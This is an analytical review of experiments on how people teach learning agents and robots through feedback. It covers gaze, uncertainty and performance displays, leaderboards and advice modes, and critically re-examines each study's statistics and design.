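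A pause alone can also be informative. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier paper with the same title as the thesis, lists gesture, gaze and hesitation among the intuitive signals a learner could give its teacher. If Sophie had stared straight ahead for five seconds, players might have guessed that it was stuck. So removing the gaze but keeping the variable pause would not remove all the information about uncertainty.

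The original experiment cannot separate these explanations because it compared a fixed pause without gaze to a variable pause with gaze. An experimenter could fill in the gaps with three further versions of the game:

- Sophie looks at its candidates but always acts after five seconds. Comparing this with a plain five-second pause would test the information alone.
- Sophie looks straight ahead, but waits longer when it has more candidates. This would show what hesitation can do without gaze.
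- Sophie looks straight ahead and waits for a random time. Any increase in suggestions after the longer waits would be due to time, because the wait would contain no information about uncertainty.

A comparison of the versions should measure training time as well as the number of actions. A learner that needs 368 actions and pauses for 1.5 seconds before each one spends about nine minutes pausing, or 18 minutes if the average pause is three seconds. Gaze could reduce the number of actions by a third and still make training take longer.

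### Leonardo and the three buttons

In another experiment in her thesis, Thomaz used a physical robot called Leonardo, with more than 20 actuators in its face. Leonardo learned from direct instruction rather than reinforcement learning. Twenty-one people taught it the names of three coloured buttons by speaking and pointing, checked that it knew them, and then had it switch them all on. The robot sometimes missed a gesture or misheard a phrase, and if the teacher didn't notice, it would learn the wrong name for a button.

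With some people, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded and blinked, and shrugged when it was confused. With the others, it looked straight ahead and expressed nothing unless they asked it a question. The experiment therefore varied whether people could see what the robot had noticed and understood. It did not vary the signal most similar to Sophie's gaze, because Leonardo looked at a button before pressing it in both versions.

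Thomaz analysed nine people in each group. To check what the robot knew, people could ask it to point to a button. Those who saw the expressive robot did this 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times in the other group (p = 0.015). They also finished sooner, in 105 seconds rather than 176, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.082). The gap was much larger in sessions with two or more errors, which took 112 seconds with the expressive robot and 293 without. But the reported averages imply that these sessions involved only six people in the expressive group and four in the other. Comparing only these sessions could also mislead, because the robot's expressions may have affected how many errors people made.

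In sessions with no more than one error, people took 41 seconds to name the buttons for the expressive robot, compared with 25 seconds for the unexpressive one. The videos suggest this was because people held their pointing gesture until the expressive robot looked at the button, and dropped it when the robot looked back at them. Without this cue, they pointed and spoke at a normal human speed, which was too fast for Leonardo's sensors. People also used the expressive robot's gaze to avoid errors. For example, if they wanted to name the blue button but the robot was staring at the red one, they would quickly name the red one instead.

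The robot's gaze slowed people down here as well, and in this case the delay was probably part of the benefit. People could tell from the gaze when the robot was ready for them, which they could not tell from a fixed pause. With Sophie, by contrast, a longer pause only gave the player more time to click.

### Previewing a single action

A preview on a screen could be more exact than Sophie's gaze. Sophie could choose the eggs and display "pick up the eggs", or show a faint image of itself holding them, instead of looking at the eggs, flour and tray. Every preview could last for the same time, which would remove one of the differences in the gaze experiment. However, a preview of one action would hide the alternatives, so the player couldn't tell whether Sophie had narrowly preferred the eggs to the flour or had no doubt at all.

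A preview comes after Sophie has chosen an action, whereas its gaze comes before the choice, when a suggestion only narrows the options. The player therefore needs a way to cancel the previewed action, and the designer has to decide what Sophie should learn from the cancellation. If the cancellation counts only as guidance, Sophie's values stay the same and it may propose the same action the next time it is in that state. The designer can instead count the cancellation as a negative reward for the planned action, as in the prototype by Knox, Stone and Breazeal.

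Silence after a preview is as ambiguous as it is in TAMER. Treating it as approval would save the player a lot of clicking, but it would reward every action an inattentive player failed to stop.

Evidence from a related method suggests that letting people control a robot's actions before it takes them is valuable. *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compares interactive reinforcement learning with SPARC in a robot teaching task. SPARC gives the user full control of the robot and treats rewards as implicit, so the user does not have to give them separately. The robot learned faster and more safely with SPARC, without a high workload for the teacher. This result is closer to Thomaz's suggestions experiment than to her gaze experiment, because SPARC changes what the person can do to the robot. To measure the value of a preview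 itself, an experimenter would have to show the next action to only one of two groups, while giving both the same power to choose or stop actions and the same time to use it.

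## Showing uncertainty or past performance

Thomaz's gaze experiment measured how people taught Sophie, but not how well Sophie learned. In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues measured both in an experiment with the computer game Tetris, using bar graphs instead of gaze. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* compared trainers who saw the learner's uncertainty, its past scores, or neither. The team published a longer analysis of the same data in 2015. People gave more feedback when they saw either graph. The learners' scores also differed between the groups, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

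### Two graphs above the board

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time onto a board, which in this version was 10 squares wide and 20 high. A completed row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The learner used TAMER to choose where each piece should land, and based its predictions on 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes.

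Trainers gave feedback with TAMER's usual two keys and could pause the game or change its speed. The control group saw only the game. Each of the other groups also saw a graph above the board. Li and colleagues made the two graphs look alike so that the groups would differ mainly in the information they received.

The uncertainty graph had one bar for each piece. Before the learner placed the piece, a pink bar showed how uncertain the learner was. If the trainer gave feedback, the program recalculated the uncertainty and left the new value on the graph as a dark blue bar. The axis was labelled only "high" and "low".

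The performance graph had one bar for each game, so the trainer could compare the current game with earlier ones. The current game's bar was pink and grew as the learner cleared lines, then turned dark blue when the game ended.

Li and colleagues recruited 70 people from more than ten countries and randomly assigned them to the groups. Their ages ranged from 19 to 63, and at least eight of them could not program. Participants trained their learners over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days. The analysis covers 51 participants: 16 in the control group, 19 with the uncertainty graph and 16 with the performance graph. To measure final performance, the experimenters had each trained learner play 20 games without a trainer and averaged the number of lines it cleared.

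### What the uncertainty bar measured

The program calculated the learner's uncertainty in the current state as

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current state to the three most similar states in which the learner has already received feedback. To find the distance between two states, the program takes the difference between them on each feature, squares these differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The graph stays empty until the trainer has given feedback three times, because the formula needs three earlier states.

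In an invented example, the three nearest states with feedback are at distances of 2, 4 and 6, so U is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. The trainer then presses a key. The current state now has feedback too, and its distance from itself is 0, so the three nearest distances become 0, 2 and 4. U falls to 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The drop is the same whether the trainer approved or disapproved, and whether or not the judgement was right.

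Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to maximise feedback. They reasoned that a trainer who wanted to lower the bar on the graph and also improve the learner would do best to give feedback on as many different states as possible. The learner did not use U, so the graph could affect learning only through the trainer.

U measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how unsure the learner is about what to do. If a trainer praises a placement and later punishes the same placement on a similar board, U is low even though the learner has received contradictory feedback. U is high on an unfamiliar board with one obviously good landing place, although the choice there may be easy. Sophie's shortlist came closer to measuring indecision, because it depended on how similar the actions' values were.

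The 46 features also include the squares of the column heights, so columns of 10 and 12 rows count as further apart than columns of 1 and 3. The bar was therefore probably most sensitive when the stack was tall and the learner was close to losing.

### Changes in training and in scores

Compared with the control group, the average results were:

| Measure | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
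|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more (p < 0.02) | 128% more (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | 565% more (p < 0.01) | 274% more (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | 165% more (p = 0.034) | 390% more (p = 0.016) |
| Final lines cleared per game (control: 926.5) | 1241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

These percentage increases come from the 2013 paper. The longer article gives them as multiples, such as "2.2 times more" instead of "220% more", which makes their exact size less clear.

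Both graphs raised engagement, but only the uncertainty graph raised the amount of feedback per piece. People with the performance graph saw nearly seven times as many pieces as the control group but pressed less than three times as many keys, so they gave about 60% less feedback per piece. People with the uncertainty graph gave about 30% more. These figures are ratios of group averages, which depend heavily on the most active trainers. The longest training run lasted about 20,000 pieces, enough to raise its group's average by more than 1,000 pieces.

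Trainers who saw the performance graph may have spent some of their extra time watching rather than training. Each piece has four squares and each row has ten, so clearing a line takes about two and a half pieces. A learner that clears 926 lines therefore places about 2,300 pieces in a single game, while everyone in the control group had stopped training within 2,800 pieces. Once a learner played well, trainers had to wait a very long time if they wanted to see the bar for the current game turn blue, and they could speed up the game and watch.

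Much of the extra feedback also came when learners had little left to gain from it. They made nearly all of their progress in the first 600 pieces, and then their scores levelled off. Longer training could still have helped if people had used the time to correct specific weaknesses, but there is no sign of this in the scores.

### How much the score differences show

The average score was 34% higher than the control group's with the performance graph and 30% lower with the uncertainty graph. Neither difference is statistically significant. The abstract of the 2015 article nevertheless states that performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information". The conclusion of the 2013 paper makes a similar claim but begins it with "Though not significant".

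The 95% confidence interval for the performance graph, roughly estimated from the p value, runs from about 700 fewer lines than the control group to about 1,300 more. For the uncertainty graph, the interval estimated in the same way runs from about 1,100 fewer to about 500 more. Either graph could therefore have raised or lowered scores. Scores varied so much between trainers that an experimenter would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 315 lines, the size observed with the performance graph.

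Li and colleagues point out that learners with the performance graph scored consistently higher during training and those with the uncertainty graph lower. This consistency is weaker evidence of the graphs' effect than it seems, because the same people trained the same learners throughout. A group that happened to include several good trainers would stay ahead at every later measurement.

In the Tetris papers, the researchers seem to have printed the threshold that each t statistic had to exceed instead of the statistic itself. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a difference. Li and colleagues print t = 1.74 beside both p = 0.034 and p < 0.02, although these comparisons have the same degrees of freedom and should have different t values. They also print t = 1.70 beside p = 0.27. Purdue University's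 *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* gives 5% thresholds of 1.740 for 17 degrees of freedom and 1.697 for 30, and all the t values in the Tetris papers match such thresholds. The p values may still be correct, but readers cannot use the printed t values to check them.

All of the tests were one-tailed, as in Thomaz's gaze experiment. Doubling the p values to allow for a change in either direction would leave the increase in key presses significant with the uncertainty graph (p = 0.032) but not with the performance graph (p = 0.068). Li and colleagues had predicted that the uncertainty graph would improve performance, but the printed p value of 0.24 for that group's scores must come from testing for a decline, since a one-tailed test for an improvement would give 0.76.

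The exclusions could also have affected the comparison. Nineteen people, more than a quarter of those recruited, either never began training or came back under the wrong identification code and so trained several learners. Excluding those who came back removed some of the more engaged trainers, since they were keen enough to train more than once. If the groups began at equal size, the uncertainty group lost four or five people and the others lost seven or eight each.

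### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a saying from research on organisations, "you get what you measure". If a manager counts the lines of code that programmers write, the programmers may write longer code that is no better. Similarly, trainers who see the number of cleared lines try to raise it, which is also the aim of the game, while trainers who see an uncertainty bar try to lower it, which they can do without improving the learner.

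The formula makes this possible, since any press lowers the bar. To find out whether people did this, Li and colleagues examined the boards that received feedback. They used principal component analysis, which combines many related features into a few summary scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The main score captured 45% of the variation and reflected stack height and the number of holes. The next captured 9% and reflected the shape of the surface, from stacks with a hump in the middle to stacks with a dip.

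All three groups commented on similar boards for the first 300 pieces. After that, people with the performance graph commented mostly on boards with a fairly level surface, while people with the uncertainty graph commented on a much wider range of shapes. The uncertainty group gave a lot of feedback on humped stacks, which the 2013 paper suggests would help learning little. Within that group, people who gave more focused feedback trained better learners.

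This is consistent with people trying to lower the bar, but there are other explanations. The uncertainty group pressed keys far more often, and more presses will usually cover a wider range of boards. A badly trained learner also builds more strange stacks for its trainer to comment on, so poor learning could have caused the wide spread of feedback rather than resulted from it. The comparison relied on looking at plots of where people pressed a key, which cannot show whether their judgement was right.

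The uncertainty graph was supposed to encourage a wide spread of feedback. If trainers judged unfamiliar boards correctly, their feedback should have taught the learner something. The saying explains the lower scores only if trainers also judged those boards carelessly, or gave them so much attention that their other feedback got worse.

In the uncertainty group, people who described themselves as more empathetic in a questionnaire trained learners that scored lower (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have reacted to a high uncertainty bar as they would to a confused pupil. This is only a hint, because Li and colleagues had predicted the opposite and calculated 24 correlations, about one of which would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

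### Simulating a distracted trainer

To test their explanation further, Li and colleagues simulated a trainer that sometimes presses a key just to lower the bar. It gives positive feedback for good placements and negative feedback for bad ones. For placements it rates as neutral, it gives random feedback with probability ε and otherwise gives none.

1. The researchers took the recorded training of the control group, who never saw the bar.
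2. They treated every placement without feedback as one that the trainer had considered neutral.
3. For each of these placements, they added positive or negative feedback at random with probability ε.
4. They trained a new TAMER learner on the altered record, and repeated the process ten times for each trainer and each value of ε.
5. They compared the learners' average uncertainty and final scores with those of the real uncertainty group.

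Random presses can do harm. Suppose the learner predicts a reward of 0.6 for a sound but unremarkable placement. With a step size of 0.1, a random +1 raises the prediction to 0.64 and a random −1 lowers it to 0.44. The average of the two is 0.54, so repeated random presses pull the prediction towards zero. They also make it fluctuate, which can change the ranking of placements with similar values. If the trainer had pressed nothing, the prediction would have stayed at 0.6.

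As ε increased, the learners' uncertainty and final scores both generally fell. At ε = 0.25, both averages were very close to those of the real uncertainty group. Li and colleagues concluded that the group's behaviour was consistent with trainers replacing a quarter of their neutral judgements with random feedback.

The model's fit is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tried six values of ε and chose the one that matched best. A single value matched two averages, which counts in the model's favour, but both were likely to move in the right direction anyway, because adding feedback anywhere lowers the uncertainty measure and adding random feedback tends to lower the score. The drop in score that the model reproduces may itself be due to chance.

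Other kinds of behaviour could produce the same averages. A trainer who looks back and forth between the bar and the board may press too late, and TAMER will credit the judgement to the wrong piece. Another trainer may take the bar seriously and try to judge unfamiliar boards, but judge them badly because they are difficult. Neither trainer is pressing at random, and each problem needs a different remedy. Moving the bar closer to the board might help the first trainer, while the second might need more time.

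Another weakness is that the simulation treats all silence as neutral judgement and adds random presses to it, although silence can mean several things in TAMER. The simulation also keeps the boards from the original recordings, whereas in a live session a bad press can change the learner's next placement, and the trainer can see the mistake and correct it.

With ε at 0.25, the simulation also matches the real group's uncertainty only for the first 400 pieces. After that, the real group's uncertainty is much lower. A value of 0.5 fits the later period better but fits the early period and the final score badly. Li and colleagues suggest that trainers became more distracted once the learner stopped improving. This is plausible, since people who can no longer raise the score may turn to the bar instead. But a model is harder to disprove if its rate of distraction can be changed at any point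 to fit the data.

More direct tests are possible. The logs of the original experiment could show whether people pressed more often when the bar was high. An experimenter could also have other people judge the same placements, then count how often their judgements disagreed with the trainer's feedback. A third group could see a fake bar that started at a random height and dropped after every press. If these trainers gave as much feedback as those with the real bar, the extra presses would come from the appeal of lowering a bar rather than from information about where the learner needed help.

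### Naming what the learner is uncertain about

The Tetris bar showed how uncertain the learner was, but not what would help it. Two experiments from 2026 tested a more specific message. Both fixed the amount of feedback people gave, so any difference in the result had to come from the quality of the feedback or how the learner used it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had twelve people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding the arm by hand. The robot was supposed to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. Their method, ASQ, looks for gaps in the demonstrations. If somebody always holds the mug upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, they may have been neglecting the laptop, or they may not care about it. The robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the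 feature and asks for more examples.

In the experiment, each person taught the robot under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it carried out a movement based on what it had learned before asking, and in the third, it stated which feature it was uncertain about before asking. People gave three demonstrations for each task. The experimenters then measured how much these demonstrations changed the true quality of the movements the robot preferred, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements.

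Quality rose by 0.021 after the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when people received no information and by 0.016 when they watched the robot move. The message was significantly better than either alternative, but the gain was small. Watching the robot was no better than receiving no information, although people could in principle have seen the mistake. They already knew all four goals, so the message helped by directing their attention, not by telling them what mattered.

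The message was always correct, because the experimenters knew which feature the earlier demonstrations had neglected. A robot that named the wrong feature could waste a person's effort. The learning algorithm also gave extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, because the teacher was attending to it, so the gain reflects the combined effect of a better-informed teacher and this weighting.

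A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), used comparisons instead of demonstrations. The robot showed two movements and the person chose the better one. Twelve people answered ten such questions for each task in each of four conditions, which varied whether a message named the uncertain feature and which of two starting points was used for the robot's beliefs. The message significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001). It helped more when the robot had also discarded its unreliable earlier beliefs about the feature, which led it to ask more relevant questions.

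With the message, people found the questions easier to answer and reported a lower workload. They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. Some liked being told where to look, but others felt constrained, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

The problem that participant identified also appeared in the simulations, where people who received the message judged only the named feature. When a single feature was uncertain, the robot learned quickly at first, but its performance declined as it asked more questions. With the robot's original beliefs left in place, its performance with the message plateaued below the level it reached without one.

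The answers show which direction is better for the named feature, but not how much that feature matters compared with the others. The robot gives each feature a weight, and the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. Suppose it has given a weight of 0.9 to keeping the mug upright. After many answers about the laptop, it raises the weight for staying away from the laptop to 0.8. The weight for keeping the mug upright can then be no more than 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The robot may start to tilt the mug to stay further from the laptop, although nobody has told it that this trade-off is a good one.

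This is a milder version of the risk in Tetris. A display that directs people's attention to one thing can take it away from others, even if every answer they give is honest. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the message as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they have not yet tested this with people. Their message also changed how the robot learned. When the robot named a feature, it assumed that the answer concerned only that feature and chose its questions accordingly, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the words on people's judgement.

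### Showing progress

A display of progress can save people from teaching what the learner already knows. Repeated teaching is a particular problem when several people share the work. For example, one family member may show a household robot where the mug goes, and another who was out at the time may then teach it the same thing.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) tested a remedy in which the learner shows the teacher a pair of examples, putting the one it believes is better first. The paper compared two ways of choosing the pair. In one, the learner picks a pair that summarises its average belief, regardless of what the teacher already knows. In the other, it estimates what the teacher thinks the learner knows and picks the pair that would best correct that estimate. For example, if the teacher taught the learner about forks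 and somebody else taught it about mugs, the corrective pair would be about mugs.

In the experiment, 101 people took turns with a simulated teacher to teach the learner. The learner ended up closer to the true goal when it used corrective pairs than when it used summaries or gave no information, but this final result also depends on what the simulated teacher taught. In the rounds taught by people, corrective pairs led to more improvement than no information, but the experiment did not show that they were better than summaries. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for telling teachers what the learner knows than for tailoring the message to each teacher.

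The Tetris performance graph instead showed people a score that did not refer to any particular skill. Such a graph needs a score, which is easy to find in Tetris but often missing in the tasks for which people use human reward. Where a reliable score exists, the learner can often learn from it directly. Where the score is a poor substitute for the real goal, the graph can lead people to reward the wrong behaviour. For example, someone who sees a chart of the dirt their vacuum cleaner has collected might reward it for going over the dirtiest rug again and again while the other rooms stay dirty.

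Without a score, people have to judge for themselves whether their feedback is working. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to this question than to how learners use feedback. The trainers of the scripted dog, for example, believed they were influencing it when they were not. A progress display could correct such mistakes, but people might stop training if it showed that their feedback had no effect.

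Changes to an interface can improve learning without any display of uncertainty or progress. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested whether people gave more useful feedback when they compared groups of movements by a simulated hopping robot instead of two at a time. With 21 minutes of feedback for each method, the average true reward was 1,043 for groups and 648 for pairs. Group comparison gave the better result in seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, it would do so in at least seven about one time in six. Fixing the time would also be useful in tests of displays, because a better result could not be due simply to people spending longer on feedback.

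Li and colleagues instead looked for ways to keep people training. They considered the performance graph the more promising of their two designs and planned to add a tournament and a hall of fame. The group later studied training by museum visitors and competition between trainers.

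## What keeps people training

A TAMER learner stops learning when its trainer stops pressing keys. Several experiments have found that people press keys often at the start of training and rarely later. The largest took place at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained learners to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) divided the training into blocks of 200 time steps and counted the steps with feedback in each block. The count rose early in training and then fell steeply, even though sessions lasted at most 15 minutes.

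### When a decline in feedback matters

A falling feedback count does not show whether trainers have lost interest, because the count can also fall when the learner makes fewer mistakes. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might respond to every mistake and praise one good action in five. If half of the robot's actions are mistakes at first, the owner gives feedback on 60 actions in every 100 (50 mistakes and 10 good actions). Once only 5 in every 100 are mistakes, the owner gives feedback on 24 (5 mistakes and 19 good actions). Feedback has fallen by 60%, but the owner still responds to every mistake. The count would fall by the same amount if a bored owner went from responding to 60 actions in every 100, good or bad, to responding to 24, but that owner would now miss about three quarters of the mistakes.

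Less feedback is therefore harmful mainly when the learner still makes mistakes or the trainer wants it to learn something new. In the museum, people could quickly teach Mario to run to the right and finish a level, which earned 100 points. Li and colleagues noticed that trainers then moved on to more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing. Mario had to unlearn some of its running to do this, and average scores fell in the middle of training. A learner at this stage needs a lot of feedback, even if it played well a few minutes earlier.

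The harm also depends on how the algorithm treats silence. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from it. Another method, SABL, tries to use the actions that get no response to infer what the trainer wants. MacGlashan and colleagues explain that it can learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. If a trainer usually punishes mistakes and rarely gives praise, their silence suggests approval. This inference is useful when the trainer is satisfied, but it could mislead the learner if the trainer has stopped watching.

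### A learner that behaves worse when feedback slows

People might give more feedback if the learner made more mistakes. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* (2012) with university students who trained TAMER learners to play Tetris.

Knox and colleagues first checked whether people give less feedback because they know they are teaching. A teacher might stop once the learner seemed good enough, while a critic might carry on. In the experiment, 27 students knew that the learner was learning from them, and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback, and their learners performed about equally well. On both measures, the data were more than four times as likely if the role made no difference as under the alternative the researchers tested.

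In the main experiment, 79 students trained one of three kinds of learner:

- A greedy learner always chose the placement with the highest predicted reward, as TAMER normally does.
- A reactive learner chose worse placements when its trainer gave feedback less often.
- A yoked learner also chose worse placements at times, but it followed the feedback record of somebody else's session with a reactive learner. This shows the effect of bad placements that are not a response to the trainer's own silence.

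To track how often the trainer gave feedback, the program updated two numbers after each placement:

a ← 0.2a + f

b ← 0.2b + 1

Both a and b start at zero, and f is 1 if the trainer gave feedback and 0 otherwise. The frequency is a/b. After a long run of feedback on every placement, a and b are both 1.25, so the frequency is 1. If the trainer then gives no feedback on one placement, a falls to 0.25 and the frequency to 0.2. A second placement without feedback lowers the frequency to 0.04, and feedback on the next raises it to about 0.81.

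The learner ranked the available placements and picked one of five at random: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one or the worst. The lower the frequency of feedback, the more likely it was to pick a poor one. Under the formula, a single silence changed these odds sharply, although the instructions told students to give feedback only when they felt it was necessary. A student who was satisfied with a placement and pressed nothing therefore got the same response as one who had stopped paying attention.

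The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The greedy learners cleared significantly more lines than the reactive learners (p = 0.015) and the yoked learners (p = 0.024). Every learner played greedily in these tests, so the deliberate mistakes must have affected what the reactive and yoked learners had learned.

The claim that bad behaviour attracts feedback is based on an analysis of only some of the trainers. Knox and colleagues reasoned that a deliberate mistake stands out only if the learner usually plays well, so they separately analysed trainers whose learners consistently cleared more than ten lines. In this group, trainers with reactive learners gave feedback more often than those with greedy learners, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

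This analysis kept 16 of the 19 people with greedy learners but only 10 of the 30 with reactive ones, partly because the researchers also removed anyone whose yoked partner had failed. People who succeed despite a learner's deliberate mistakes may be unusually diligent and might have given a lot of feedback to any learner. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the article's claim to have established "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention".

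Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower scores. Bad placements may have taught the learners less, because they help a learner tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, while good play depends on telling the best move from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. To test these explanations, the researchers propose relabelling all the recorded placements with one fixed rule instead of using the trainers' own judgements. If the greedy learners still scored higher, the placements would be at least part of the problem.

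A display informs the trainer and leaves the learner free to choose the action it rates highest, whereas deliberate mistakes change the examples the learner learns from. The trainer also cannot tell whether the learner chose a bad placement on purpose or rated it highly. Someone who judges actions against the learner's usual behaviour, as people did with the virtual dog, might start to praise mediocre moves. A message such as "no feedback on the last ten moves" could draw the trainer's attention without these problems, although people might learn to ignore it.

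### Ranking learners on a leaderboard

Competition could motivate trainers without making the learner play badly. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) had 85 people train Tetris learners through a Facebook app. One group used the basic TAMER interface, and another saw the performance graph from the earlier Tetris experiment. A third also saw a leaderboard comparing their learner with those of their Facebook friends and all other users. A fourth had the leaderboard and received Facebook notifications about their ranking when they were not using the app.

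People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave feedback on more placements, and their learners cleared more lines. The paper gives no significance test for the difference in lines.

Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, which can happen when a few people train for much longer while the typical person trains for less. The additional training did not lead to better learners.

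Li and colleagues also recorded how often people moved the mouse pointer over the leaderboard's tabs, as a rough measure of attention. People who did this more often trained for longer (r = 0.60 without notifications and 0.89 with them), and their learners performed better (r = 0.72 and 0.67). These correlations cannot show that the leaderboard caused the extra training, because anyone who trains for longer has more time to look at it, and people with high-ranking learners have more reason to look.

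*Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) also reports on 85 participants but concludes that notifications did improve learning. Its further analysis rated the learners by a score that "could be optimized from the trainer's perspective", and by that score notifications helped people train better learners. A different score is reasonable if trainers wanted something other than cleared lines, as some of the museum visitors evidently did. But researchers need to choose the score before they see the results, because with enough measures, one is likely to favour any given group.

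### Competition in the museum

The museum experiment tested a leaderboard among people who knew each other. Groups of up to four relatives or friends trained their learners at the same time in one room, at separate tables facing away from each other's screens. Everyone saw a performance graph, and some groups also saw a leaderboard with each member's first name, rank and latest score. The researchers told some people, with and without the leaderboard, that their facial expressions would also train the learner, although only key presses did. The analysis covers 498 people.

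Publications on this experiment differ on the leaderboard's effect. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, found that it increased feedback among people who had been told only about key presses (p = 0.05). The effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variation between people. The reported effect sizes also match one-tailed tests, and a test for a change in either direction would give p of about 0.10. Among people told to use their faces, the increase was smaller still (p = 0.15). Learners scored higher with the leaderboard in both comparisons, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 and 0.21).

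*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reported that competition significantly improved learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). The 2020 article by Li and colleagues also reported better learning, but described the increase in feedback as a non-significant trend.

In the 2020 analysis, the researchers grouped learners by the game level they usually reached, then compared those trained with and without the leaderboard at each level. This can mislead, because the level depends on how well the learner plays. Suppose the leaderboard made the weakest learners in the top group slightly worse, so that they dropped into the middle group. The top group's average would rise without them, and the middle group's average could rise too, if they still played better than most of the others there. Competition would seem to help at both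 levels, although no learner had improved.

Besides creating rivalry, a leaderboard shows trainers what a learner can achieve. A trainer whose learner has scored 30 points might continue after seeing that their sister's learner has scored 120, even if they don't care about winning. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing some trainers the scores of an unnamed, well-trained learner instead of their relatives' scores.

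The researchers recorded trainers' faces because they hoped facial expressions could supply feedback when trainers got tired of pressing keys. They trained a program to guess from a video of the trainer's face whether a key press was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time for trainers with neither the leaderboard nor the instruction to use their faces, and 78% of the time for trainers with both. Random guessing was right about half the time.

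The program examined only the second before and the second after each press, so its accuracy does not show that faces provide useful feedback once people have stopped pressing. Trainers may also smile for reasons unrelated to the learner, especially when their family is in the room.

### Judging actions or recommending them

How people engage may also depend on what they are asked to do. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared people who judged a learner's actions with people who recommended its next action. "Informative" in the title refers to these recommendations, not to informative behaviour by the learner, which showed nothing beyond its ordinary actions.

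Twenty students, ten in each group, each trained one learner to rock a car out of a valley, as in the early TAMER experiment. The researchers told everyone the solution beforehand, which is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving until it stops on the slope, then accelerate the other way. At each step, students had half a second to press a key. Those who judged could approve or disapprove of the learner's last action, and those who recommended could choose left or right for the next one. Students stopped when they thought the learner had learned the task or when they got tired.

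Students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and on almost twice the share of available steps (p = 0.11). Their advice was also almost twice as accurate, which was by far the clearest difference. Bignold and colleagues treated p values of up to 0.1146 as significant, mainly because the sample was small. This threshold equals the p value of one of their own results, that students who recommended actions thought the learner followed their advice better. Neither this result nor the difference in the share of steps would be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

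Bignold and colleagues conclude that people who recommend actions are willing to help for longer, but their averages give little support for this. On average, the students who recommended actions advised on about twice as many steps as the other group and about twice the share of steps, which suggests that they gave advice more often during sessions of similar length. This is only a rough calculation from group averages. In the questionnaire, most students in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent.

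The difference in accuracy may come mostly from timing. If the car is rolling to the right and the learner wrongly accelerates to the left, one student might disapprove while another recommends accelerating to the right. Both presses arrive one step late. By then the learner may already be accelerating to the right, in which case the disapproval counts against a correct action. The recommendation is still correct because the car is still rolling to the right. This explanation fits Bignold and colleagues' finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the correct action changes.

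Recommending an action may also have required less attention to the learner. A student who knew the rule could watch which way the car was moving and press the matching key without noticing what the learner had chosen. Students who judged actions had to follow each choice within half a second. Showing the next action early might help these students more, because they would have time to prepare a judgement. Bignold and colleagues did not test this, and the learner's performance was not the main focus of their study.

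### What engagement figures leave out

People who quit early or barely take part are important evidence about engagement, but researchers often exclude them. Knox and colleagues removed nine people from the yoked group, four from the reactive group and two from the greedy group for giving hardly any feedback or not training for long enough. If deliberate mistakes put some people off, these exclusions would hide part of the effect. The museum researchers also excluded a visitor who quit after five minutes.

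Trainers who quit can also distort a graph of feedback over time. Suppose one trainer gives feedback on 40 of every 200 steps and another on 10, for an average of 25. If the less active trainer quits, the average rises to 40 when researchers count only the people still training and falls to 20 when they count the absent trainer as zero, even though the remaining trainer gives as much feedback as before. Researchers would avoid both problems by reporting how many people are still training alongside how much feedback each of them gives.

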